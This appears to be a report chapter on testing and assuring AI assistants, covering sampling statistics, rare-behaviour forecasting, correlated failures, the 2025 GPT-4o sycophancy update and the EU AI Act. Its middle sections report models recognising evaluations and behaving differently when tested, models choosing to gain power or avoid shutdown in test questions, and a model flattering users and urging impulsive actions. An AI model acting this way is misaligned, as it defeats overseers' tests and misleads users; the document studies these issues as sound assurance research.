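An assistant has to be much better than the limit to have a fair chance of passing every test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 3,000 messages, it will get through 3,000 tests without a failure only 37 percent of the time. With one failure, the tests support only a failure rate below about 1 in 630, rather than 1 in 1,000. If the clinic then fixes that answer, it needs new tests to support the stronger figure, because it has adjusted the assistant to the old ones.

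The clinic also needs a separate failure rate for chest pain, where mistakes are most dangerous. If 1 percent of messages describe chest pain, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 30 of them. Even if the model handles all 30 correctly, the clinic can claim only that the failure rate for chest pain is below about 1 in 10. To claim 1 in 1,000, it has to test 3,000 chest pain messages without a failure.

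### Conditions on the tests

The calculation assumes that the clinic draws its test messages the way real messages arrive. Bloomfield and Rushby call this very demanding, even for a target of one failure in a thousand. Testers must know accurately how people will use the system, sample correctly from that use, and reproduce the setting in which the system will run. Using the system "randomly" doesn't meet these requirements. Doctors who invent test messages will probably write clearer ones than a frightened patient typing on a phone.

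The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the clinic takes 100 messages and has software reword each one 30 times, producing 3,000 tests. If the assistant nearly always treats the 30 versions of a message alike, the 3,000 tests provide little more evidence than 100 tests would, which is enough to support a rate of about 3 in 100.

The testers must also judge each answer correctly. If the doctors notice only half of the bad answers, finding none in 3,000 answers supports a maximum error rate of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000.

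Finally, the system has to stay the same, including its model, its instructions and its collection of medical leaflets.

Khlaaf has a more basic objection to this sort of calculation. Hardware fails at random as parts wear out, whereas software fails systematically, meaning that each flaw has a definite cause and only a design change removes it. She argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design problems that cause software to fail.

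In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) accept that a program is simply correct or incorrect. They argue that its errors still have a meaningful rate, because its inputs come from the outside world in an unpredictable order, which makes the errors appear random. This seems right for the clinic, where the randomness lies mainly in which patient writes next. Language models add some randomness of their own, since the software usually picks each token partly by chance. Khlaaf's point still limits what the clinic learns, because a low measured error rate would not reveal that all the failures came from, say, patients who take a certain blood thinner.

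### What engineers concluded about testing alone

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, were sceptical about testing for a different reason, the time it would take. Aircraft software may have to fail less than once in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that one copy of such a system would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

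They also examined whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In one program, removing six bugs had reduced the failure rate from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for aircraft after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

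One exception, which bears on agents, is a system that receives few inputs in use, because testers can run many years' worth of them quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. The clinic could run a year of messages through its assistant overnight. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers also have to determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Medical advice takes much longer to check than to produce.

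Other specialists reached similar conclusions. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, shows that one can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini had considered the same problem for ultra-dependable software in 1993. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

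*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, does this calculation for cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same rule of three, a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the test would take longer if anyone died. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

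More common failures need much less testing. Reported injuries were about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough.

### Covering scenarios instead of counting tests

Vehicle engineers partly avoid this problem by choosing which situations to test. They can stage a child running out from behind a parked van, on a track or in simulation, rather than waiting for it to happen, and vary the speed, distance and light. They can then combine the results with estimates of how often each scenario occurs, as in Smart and Stetson's sum.

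Roads suit this method because much of what can happen depends on a few measurable quantities, such as another vehicle's position and speed, and nearby values often lead to similar results. If the car stops in time for a pedestrian at 28 mph and at 32 mph, it will most likely do so at 30 mph, though this isn't guaranteed with a neural network. Decades of crash records also help engineers see which scenarios they have missed.

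Text has no obvious equivalent of 28, 30 and 32 mph. "The pain has gone" and "the pain has gone to my arm" differ by only three words, but only the second should send the patient to hospital. Two messages can also describe the same heart attack without sharing a word. The clinic should still list scenarios such as chest pain, a rash or a question about dosage. But passing a test in one of these scenarios is weaker evidence about the rest of the scenario than it would be on a road, because patients can phrase a message in so many ways and might mention so many other facts.

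Software testers use a more systematic technique called combinatorial testing. Suppose the clinic describes each message by ten factors, such as the main symptom, the patient's age group and the language, with four possible values for each. That gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. But there are only 720 pairs of values, such as "over 75" with "writes in Polish", and each test covers 45 of them. A few dozen well-chosen tests can therefore cover every pair.

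These tests take little work and would reveal any pair of values that always makes the assistant fail. However, they can easily miss a failure that requires three values together, for example an elderly patient who takes a blood thinner and asks about ibuprofen. Even if they cover 100 percent of the pairs on the clinic's list, they can also miss a failure that a pair causes only with certain wording, or one that depends on a factor nobody listed. And they don't yield a failure rate, because the testers chose the combinations for variety and not for how often patients send them.

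Combinatorial coverage is more meaningful when the inputs consist of a few fields, as they would if the insurer's claim sorter accepted claims only through a web form. For free text, it is a good way to find failures early, before the clinic spends 250 hours of a doctor's time on a random sample.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

An ordinary test records only whether the model failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close the model came to failing. Because a language model's output varies, a tester can send it the same query many times and measure the share of responses that show an unwanted behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues call this share the query's elicitation probability. A query that looks harmless after one try may produce the unwanted behaviour once in 5,000 tries.

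The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of every query in a test set, perhaps 1,000 of them.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a straight line that relates how extreme a query is (the worst in 100, the worst in 1,000) to its elicitation probability, after transforming both onto suitable scales.
4. Extend the line to estimate the worst query in 10,000 or 100,000.

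The transformation comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate things like the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability of the worst query in n, the line in step 3 means that −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Here is an example with invented figures:

| | −ln Q | Elicitation probability |
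|---|---|---|
| Worst query in 100 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Worst query in 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Worst query in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8% |
| Worst query in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.25 | 29% |

This model would very probably look safe in a test of 1,000 queries with one answer each. The forecast for 100,000 queries is that one of them will produce the behaviour nearly a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce those instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have been far off, though mostly for very small probabilities. A simpler statistical method had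 an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the probability 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they would make a developer overconfident.

Another experiment by Jones and colleagues is closer to a scoped deployment. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions that assigned a model to jobs in areas such as sales and medicine, then gave it multiple-choice questions about whether to do things like gain power or avoid being shut down. In cases where no instructions in the test set had made the model more likely than not to choose the bad option, their forecasts of the highest probability of that choice in the larger set were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The improvement is small and the task is artificial, and they caution that a model's multiple-choice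 answers may not reflect what it does in open-ended use.

The clinic would have trouble using the method for medical advice. In the most realistic experiment, the researchers collected at least a million answers, 100 or more to each of 10,000 queries, and had software check them for a keyword. A keyword check can't identify bad advice about a tight chest. The method is better suited to failures that software can recognise, such as an attempt to open another patient's record.

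It also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. The researchers forecast what happens when there are more queries, up to about a thousand times as many, but not what happens when the queries change. They note that this could happen if users find new uses for a model or adversaries adapt their queries to it.

### People who look for failures

Most of the clinic's patients want good advice, but a few people may try to make the assistant fail, perhaps to get a sick note they aren't entitled to or to embarrass the clinic.

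Someone trying to get around the restriction can succeed through repetition alone. Suppose a request succeeds once in 1,000 tries because the model's output varies. Someone who sends it 3,000 times has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once, by the same arithmetic that gave the rule of three. A person who learns from each refusal and changes the wording will usually need far fewer attempts. Once a message works, other people can copy it, and its share of all messages may rise from one in a billion to one in a hundred within a week.

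A random sample of past messages therefore supports no claim about messages from people who are searching for failures. The clinic could hire testers to search as well. Jones and colleagues note that testers may find failures so rare that no user would ever come across them, and may miss others by looking in the wrong place. A search that finds no failures is still evidence, but its strength depends on the testers' skill and persistence, and no formula like 3/n converts it into a failure rate.

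Limiting the number of attempts helps. If the clinic's software allows each patient 20 messages a day, the person with the one-in-1,000 request would need 150 days to send it 3,000 times, or 150 accounts to do it in one day. The clinic still needs exposure limits for anything worth stealing.

### Models that recognise a test

Sampling also relies on the model behaving the same way in a test as in use. Software usually does, but language models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

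Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, identified tests 12.5 percent of the time. Its 2026 successor, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 45.5 percent of the time. Yet the rate at which the models mentioned a test without being asked fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. A developer who only searched the models' written reasoning for remarks about tests would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. (The question itself may have prompted the models to think about tests, so the 45.5 percent is not necessarily the share they had noticed at the time.)

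In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models and found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated test questions from real users' messages better than chance. Every model scored above 0.7 at its best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. But at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the internal signal for a question had little relation to what the model wrote about it.

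That internal signal is weaker evidence than it may seem. Test questions differ from ordinary messages in style and subject, and a model could detect those differences without the idea of a test affecting its answers. The researchers found that strengthening the signal made the three models with clear results write about tests more often, so the signal has some connection with that idea.

Donnelly and colleagues wanted a model that would show when it classified a prompt as a test, so they trained a 27-billion-parameter model to put the symbol § in its reply in those cases and not to mention testing in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7 percent of answers to a well-known multiple-choice exam, 5.0 percent of answers to a set of harmful requests used for safety testing, and 14.8 percent of answers to real users. The model seems to have relied on exam-like features, so it misclassified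 many safety tests as real use and some real use as tests.

The researchers then checked whether existing methods of reading a model's internal activity could predict when the symbol would appear. None did so reliably, even though this model relied on fairly obvious cues. For now, a clinic could not use such a detector to find and discard the tests that its assistant had recognised.

Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues review experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and others in which it had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of one leading model's alignment. The evaluator considered the results unreliable because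 the model so often produced statements that it was being tested.

Suppose the clinic's assistant recognises 45.5 percent of 3,000 tests and behaves unusually well in those. If the other 1,635 tests are a fair sample of real messages, they still support a failure rate below roughly 1 in 545, so losing nearly half the tests weakens the evidence only moderately. The result would be much worse if the assistant recognised precisely the tests in which it would otherwise have misbehaved. That is plausible for tests of deliberate misconduct, which often involve contrived temptations, but less so for ordinary mistakes. A model that misreads a dosage in use will probably misread it in a test as well, although it might be more careful, or refer more people to hospital, if it recognised the test.

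A narrow deployment is easier to test without giving the assistant many clues that it is being tested. With patients' consent, the clinic can take messages they really sent and run them through the same software and instructions that the assistant will have in use. This works best for a patient's first message, because if the assistant replies differently from the nurse who originally answered, the rest of the recorded conversation no longer fits and somebody has to play the patient.

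### Continuing the test after release

The clinic can avoid some of these problems by continuing to test during actual use. At first, the assistant could draft replies to live messages while nurses write the ones that patients receive. Next, it could send replies after a nurse approves each one, and then answer a small share of patients on its own. Network engineers do something similar with a canary rollout, in which they apply a change to a small part of a system first and software reverses it if measurements get worse. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) includes such rollouts in its proposed safeguards for AI agents that run computer networks. The review found fairly strong evidence about agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence about agents that change the network.

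Messages in live use come from real patients, so the clinic no longer has to guess what patients will write. Live use also adds test cases without anyone having to invent them. Suppose the assistant handles 300 conversations a day and nurses check them all. After the initial 3,000 tests and a month of use without a failure, the clinic has 12,000 clean cases and can claim a failure rate below 1 in 4,000. After a year without a failure, it can claim a rate below about 1 in 37,000. Showing a rate below 1 in a million would take 27 years, and the provider will have replaced the model many times by then.

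Earlier knowledge can reduce the number of tests, and Bayesian statistics is a way to take account of it. Bloomfield and Rushby start from a rule of thumb: if a system has run for n hours without failing and one knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about 50–50. But suppose engineers have examined the design so thoroughly that they are 95 percent confident it contains no faults. After n clean hours, they can then expect another 10n. In the simplest version of the calculation, c is the prior probability that the system has no faults, and x is the chance that a faulty system would have passed the first n hours anyway. Then:

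P(the next 10n hours are clean) ≥ (c + (1 − c)x¹¹) / (c + (1 − c)x)

Nobody knows x, so the engineers assume its worst-case value. The result is about 96 percent when c is 0.95 and about 60 percent when c is 0.5.

The engineers can use this to release a system in stages, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. On its first day, a new aircraft type needs only enough evidence for the first year, when few aircraft are flying, rather than for a billion hours. That year's experience then supports the next. People who fly early accept a somewhat greater risk per flight. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is ethically sound if the risk is tolerable from the start.

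But most of the 96 percent comes from the engineers' prior confidence in the design, and nobody would be 95 percent confident that a large language model has no faults. The shop can claim the tenfold bonus for the few dozen lines of code in its refund cap, but not for the model behind it. The clinic can still use Bayesian methods more modestly. If another clinic has run the same assistant on similar patients, and its record counts as 1,000 clean tests, then 2,000 new ones bring the total to 3,000, though how many tests the record should count as is a matter of judgment.

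Monitoring in use works only if somebody finds out about the failures. The shop will hear about a bad refund from its accountants. But a man who takes an antacid for a heart attack may end up in a different hospital, and the clinic may never connect his heart attack to the conversation. To catch such failures, the clinic would have to follow up a sample of patients, or have a nurse read a share of the conversations for as long as the assistant runs. Fixing the failures that are found is worthwhile even if the fixes are imperfect. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer over time, even while it keeps operating. But each repair to a language model changes the system, so the clinic has to decide how many of its old clean cases still count.

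How much testing is necessary depends on the harm a failure could do. Bloomfield and Rushby call one failure in a thousand weak assurance, but it is plenty for the refund agent. At 50 refunds a day and $100 each, that rate would cost the shop at most $5 a day on average, and the cap limits the loss to $5,000 if the tests were misleading. The shop could reasonably stop after 3,000 tests.

The clinic has no cap to rely on. Suppose its triage nurses miss one heart attack in every 10,000 conversations about chest pain (an invented figure). To show that the assistant does no worse, the clinic would need 30,000 such conversations without a miss, and a doctor would need about 2,500 hours to check them. A large hospital group could afford that, but it would have to repeat most of the work whenever the model changed.

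## What happens to risk when one model runs in many deployments?

The clinic, the shop and the insurer can each decide what failure rate to accept for their own patients or customers. None of them has a reason to add its failures to anyone else's. But if all three run the same model, along with thousands of other operators, somebody should work out the model-level risk, meaning the model's combined risk across all its deployments.

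### Adding up small risks

If a model carries out N tasks and has a probability p of making a serious error in each, the expected number of serious errors is Np. If the errors are also independent, the chance of at least one is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose 10,000 operators each give the model 1,000 tasks a day, and it makes one serious error per million tasks on average. That comes to 10 million tasks and an average of ten serious errors a day. A day without a serious error would occur about once in 60 years.

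A single operator would see one serious error every 1,000 days on average and would have a 69 percent chance of seeing none in its first year, so it could reasonably call the model reliable. To bring the total across all 10,000 deployments down to one serious error a year, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 3.65 billion. By the rule of three, showing that the model had reached that rate would take 11 billion tasks without a serious error, which is three years of work by all the deployments.

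Exposure limits add up too. The refund agent can pay out at most $5,000 a day. If 10,000 shops run agents with the same cap, together they could pay out $50 million in a day. Each shop could probably survive its share, but a company that insured all of them might not survive the total.

Using the model can be worthwhile even if the total number of failures is large. People doing the same ten million tasks would also make errors, and if every operator gains more than it loses on average, so do the operators as a group. The total matters more when the losses fall on people who get none of the gains, or when a single failure anywhere would be a catastrophe. It also matters whether failures that average ten a day are spread evenly or cluster on a few days.

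### When failures arrive together

The expected number of errors is the same whether or not the errors are independent, but their spread is not. In the example, each deployment has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error on a given day. Call that chance q, let N now stand for the 10,000 deployments, and let r be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the number of deployments that fail in a day is:

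Var(count) = N × q(1 − q) × [1 + (N − 1)r]

If failures are uncorrelated, the last factor is 1 and there are between 4 and 16 failures on most days. Even a small correlation makes the factor very large when there are 10,000 deployments.

| Correlation r | Variance, relative to independence | A pattern that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | around 10 failures on most days |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 | around 1,000 failures on one day in 100, none on other days |
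| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 failures on one day in 1,000, none on other days |

All three rows average ten failures a day, but in the last row 10,000 happen together, with a 1 in 1,000 chance on any given day. Correlation makes failures much worse when people have to deal with the consequences. Hospitals across a country can cope with ten badly advised patients a day, but probably not with 10,000 in one afternoon. Correlation would help if one failure were as bad as 10,000, because fewer days would have any failure at all.

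Correlation also undermines insurance, which depends on good outcomes in some places offsetting losses in others. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So et al., 2026) splits the variance of an average into a part that shrinks as more deployments are included and a part, proportional to the correlation, that doesn't. An insurer couldn't reduce that second part even by covering a million deployments.

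Reliability engineers call the failure of several parts from shared root causes a common-cause failure. Suppose a power station has ten backup pumps, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in 10²⁰ attempts. If just 1 percent of each pump's failures come from a problem that disables them all, such as contaminated oil, all ten fail about once in 10,000 attempts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that when inspectors find a deficiency in one component, the possibility that similar components share it is often a substantial part of the risk.

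The size of r for deployments of one model depends on the kind of failure. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the failure correlation of agents on a shared base model near one, and concludes that a bank should add up their risks with no allowance for diversification. Assuming a correlation near one is a sensible precaution against some events, but it seems too high for everyday mistakes. If the refund agent misreads a crumpled receipt in Leeds, that doesn't cause the insurer's agent to misread a claim in Lisbon, because the two agents have different inputs.

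Failures are most likely to coincide when their trigger reaches many deployments at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which looks at AI agents from an insurer's point of view, lists several such triggers, including a phrase that gets around many models' safeguards, malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another, and a flaw in a protocol that nearly all agents use to reach their tools. Even retiring a popular model would change the risks of many businesses at the same time. The paper notes as a mitigating factor that a provider usually has several families of models, which may fail in different ways.

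### Do different models make different mistakes?

The obvious remedy is for operators to use different models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much models actually differ, using several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

In a set of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, with more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

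These percentages show how often two models make the same mistake when both have made one, so they are not values of r, which depends on how often both fail at all. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. Still, an operator who switches from one leading model to another should expect many of the same errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate how diverse a set of models is.

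Ross and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated stock trading. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and set aside the part of each model's behaviour that followed the gap between a stock's price and its true value. The remaining behaviour was more similar in pairs of more capable models. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. The evidence is only suggestive, because seven models give just 21 overlapping pairs.

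They also showed that similar behaviour across models can be helpful. In a simulated market, prices followed the true value more closely as models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every model the same eight pieces of commentary, which falsely stated that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When only models were trading, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The models could see the correct value throughout, but one model traded in the right direction only 42 percent of the time.

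*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) measured joint failures more directly. It repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program and their errors coincided far more often than chance would predict. In the new experiment, AI coding agents wrote the programs, using 23 models and three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed a preliminary test were run on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, so the shared cause lay partly outside the models.

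A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the possible trios had no failures. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been less than one. An operator can reasonably expect some benefit from a second model, but should measure it before putting a number in a safety case.

### Turned down everywhere

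The ten pumps were there to back each other up. Deployments of a model usually aren't meant as backups, but people often use them that way. A patient who doubts one clinic's advice asks another clinic, and someone turned down for one job applies for another. If both places use the same model, the second attempt may help very little.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization and measure it with a ratio:

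H = (observed share of people whom every system fails) / (share expected if the systems failed independently)

If three employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of applicants and their errors are independent, all three would wrongly reject 0.1 percent of applicants. If the actual share is 2 percent, then H, the ratio of the actual share to the share expected from independent errors, is 20. Each employer's error rate is 10 percent in both cases, so auditing one employer at a time would miss the difference.

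In the experiments, systems that shared training data generally had a higher H. Sharing a general-purpose model gave mixed results. On photographs of faces, systems built on a shared model were less alike in their failures than systems trained from scratch, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The way developers adapted the shared model also affected H. H was consistently higher for individuals than for racial groups, so checks for unfairness to groups could overlook a person whom every system rejects. The experiments used small models by today's standards, and none involved real hiring.

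Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with newer language models and real résumés. Each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent would have received no interviews. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20 percent received none. With one shared model, it would be 75 percent, because every firm would interview the same quarter. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of these rejections were errors.

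The term "algorithmic monoculture" describes many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with a single crop that one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or uses a more accurate ranking that both can buy. If both buy it, the firm that hires second must take the second candidate on the list. With an independent ranking of similar quality, that firm could often hire the top candidate on its own list, who is better on average than the second candidate on the shared one.

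When two firms can each choose applicants using either their own staff or the same algorithm, both can end up hiring worse people by using the algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their staff. Under two fairly mild conditions, there is always an algorithm with this effect that each firm would still do best to use, whatever the other does. A sufficiently accurate algorithm, however, would improve hiring overall.

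Kim and colleagues found this tension between accuracy and diversity in their simulation. Firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model and best with the latest model from each company, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the extra correlation. When all firms used one model, applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they preferred, since the same people received several offers and could choose.

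A provider might be able to reduce homogenization without losing accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier work showing that many tasks have numerous equally accurate models that disagree about particular people. Giving employers different models would spread the mistakes across different applicants, though this may be little comfort to a rejected applicant whom another model would have accepted.

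### An update that reached everyone

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and made it too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing it on April 24 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

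The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the update. It later suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined badly. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

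A trial on a small share of users, like the canary rollouts that network engineers use, is meant to stop a bad change before it spreads. The trial here measured whether people liked the answers, which was close to the cause of the problem. A longer trial with the same measurements might therefore have been just as reassuring.

The update changed how ChatGPT behaved, even though none of its users had done anything differently. By Friday, a person who had relied on it for months to talk through a difficult marriage was getting advice from a different version. Engineers would call the update a common cause, because one change affected many users at once. But the update was to ChatGPT itself, and companies that build their own products on a model may be able to choose when to adopt a new version.

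Having one shared model also made the repair faster. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Correcting 10,000 separately built systems would have taken much longer. (The operator's problem of keeping the same permissions when the model inside changes comes up again when boundaries are widened.)

### Harms that no single operator can see

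In the example with ten serious errors a day, suppose a tenth have the same cause, such as a misunderstanding about one blood thinner. Across all deployments, this would happen 365 times a year, often enough to reveal a pattern. A single operator would see it about once in 27 years and would probably treat it as a freak event, so somebody has to collect reports from many operators to find the pattern.

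Users can also deliberately spread misuse across deployments. A fraudster might ask a sales assistant to list a hospital's finance staff, a writing tool to draft an urgent but friendly email to one of them, and a coding agent to build a login page. Each operator sees an ordinary request and stays within its operating envelope, but none of them can see the combination that causes the harm.

The company that provides the model may be better placed because it can examine many requests together. But if the fraudster uses three different companies' products, the provider may see three business customers rather than one person. If the tools run on downloaded models, no provider sees the requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that when a model serves many sectors, developers and regulators struggle to track its uses, which makes comprehensive testing before release very hard.

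Deployments can also affect each other. A customer's agent might negotiate with a shop's refund agent, and testing either agent alone wouldn't show what happens when they respond to each other thousands of times a day.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety make sense only in a specified context. Khlaaf's proposal to assess one application at a time rests on a similar view.

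Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be normal, and the model never sees the malicious page behind the link, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that the main defences against misuse should be where the harm would occur, as with email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

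AI developers nevertheless make many safety decisions one model at a time. OpenAI, for instance, checks whether a model that may be at or near the limit of current abilities could cause severe harm in areas such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Under frameworks like this, a model that crosses a stated ability threshold needs stronger safeguards, whatever its customers intend to do with it.

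Suppose 10,000 operators each run 1,000 tasks a day on the same model, and one task in a billion is part of an attempt at a serious cyberattack. Together, the operators would receive one such request every 100 days, but an individual operator would receive one about every 2,700 years. No operator would spend money guarding against a risk that rare, but the provider can justify a safeguard that protects all of them. The provider is also often the only party that can test the model thoroughly.

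Narayanan and Kapoor allow for some of this. They accept that models should refuse a few kinds of request in any context, such as those for sexual images of children, and they say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and to malicious instructions hidden in a model's inputs. They also favour monitoring by providers of how customers use their models. A reviewer who can see hundreds of requests from one account has far more evidence than a model judging one request at a time.

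*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or deployment. This is probably right, because the two sides are often answering different questions. McDermid, Jia and Habli, safety researchers at the University of York, distinguish these questions in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). They use "downstream" for the safety of a system in its context of use, such as a robotaxi driving in the conditions it was designed for. "Upstream" safety covers dangers that go beyond any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

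The clinic's failure rate for chest pain is downstream, and testing the model alone can't measure it. The ability to find and exploit security holes is largely upstream, because the model brings it to every deployment. A threshold for such an ability can also trigger measures outside the model, such as restricting access to vetted customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.1. But a threshold can't show that the thousands of deployments below it are safe.

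The remaining disagreement is about how much a model adds to what people could already do. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information about making pathogens was readily available online and that the hard part was the laboratory work. Their claim was about the models of early 2024 and has to be checked again for more capable ones. They themselves recommend testing models to get early warning of new abilities.

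### How the EU AI Act handles both levels

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for systems and for models. It classifies a system as high-risk if its intended use is on a list including hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, so the clinic's assistant might qualify. The insurer's claim sorter probably wouldn't if it handles burst pipes, because the insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. Providers of high-risk systems must manage foreseeable risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy.

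The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply however a model is used. All providers must supply documentation. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has the abilities that create such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, which makes it one of the few laws that count deployments.

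The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) turns these duties into more specific commitments. Signing it is voluntary, and a company can comply with the Act in other ways. Its safety chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, asks a developer to:

- write a safety framework with measurable levels of risk, and decide in advance what it will accept
- assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation
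- send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, usually with evidence from independent evaluators
- monitor the model after release and report serious incidents, within ten days if the model may have contributed to a death

The first commitment resembles the companies' own thresholds for each model. Monitoring and incident reports could help the developer spot the pattern that no clinic would notice on its own, if clinics tell the developer when something goes wrong.

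The two sets of rules have different timetables. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them from August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The high-risk rules were also due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In late 2026, the Commission can therefore enforce the Act's rules for the model inside the clinic's assistant, but the Act's high-risk requirements for the assistant itself are more than a year away.

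## How are boundaries widened for robotaxis and for AI agents?

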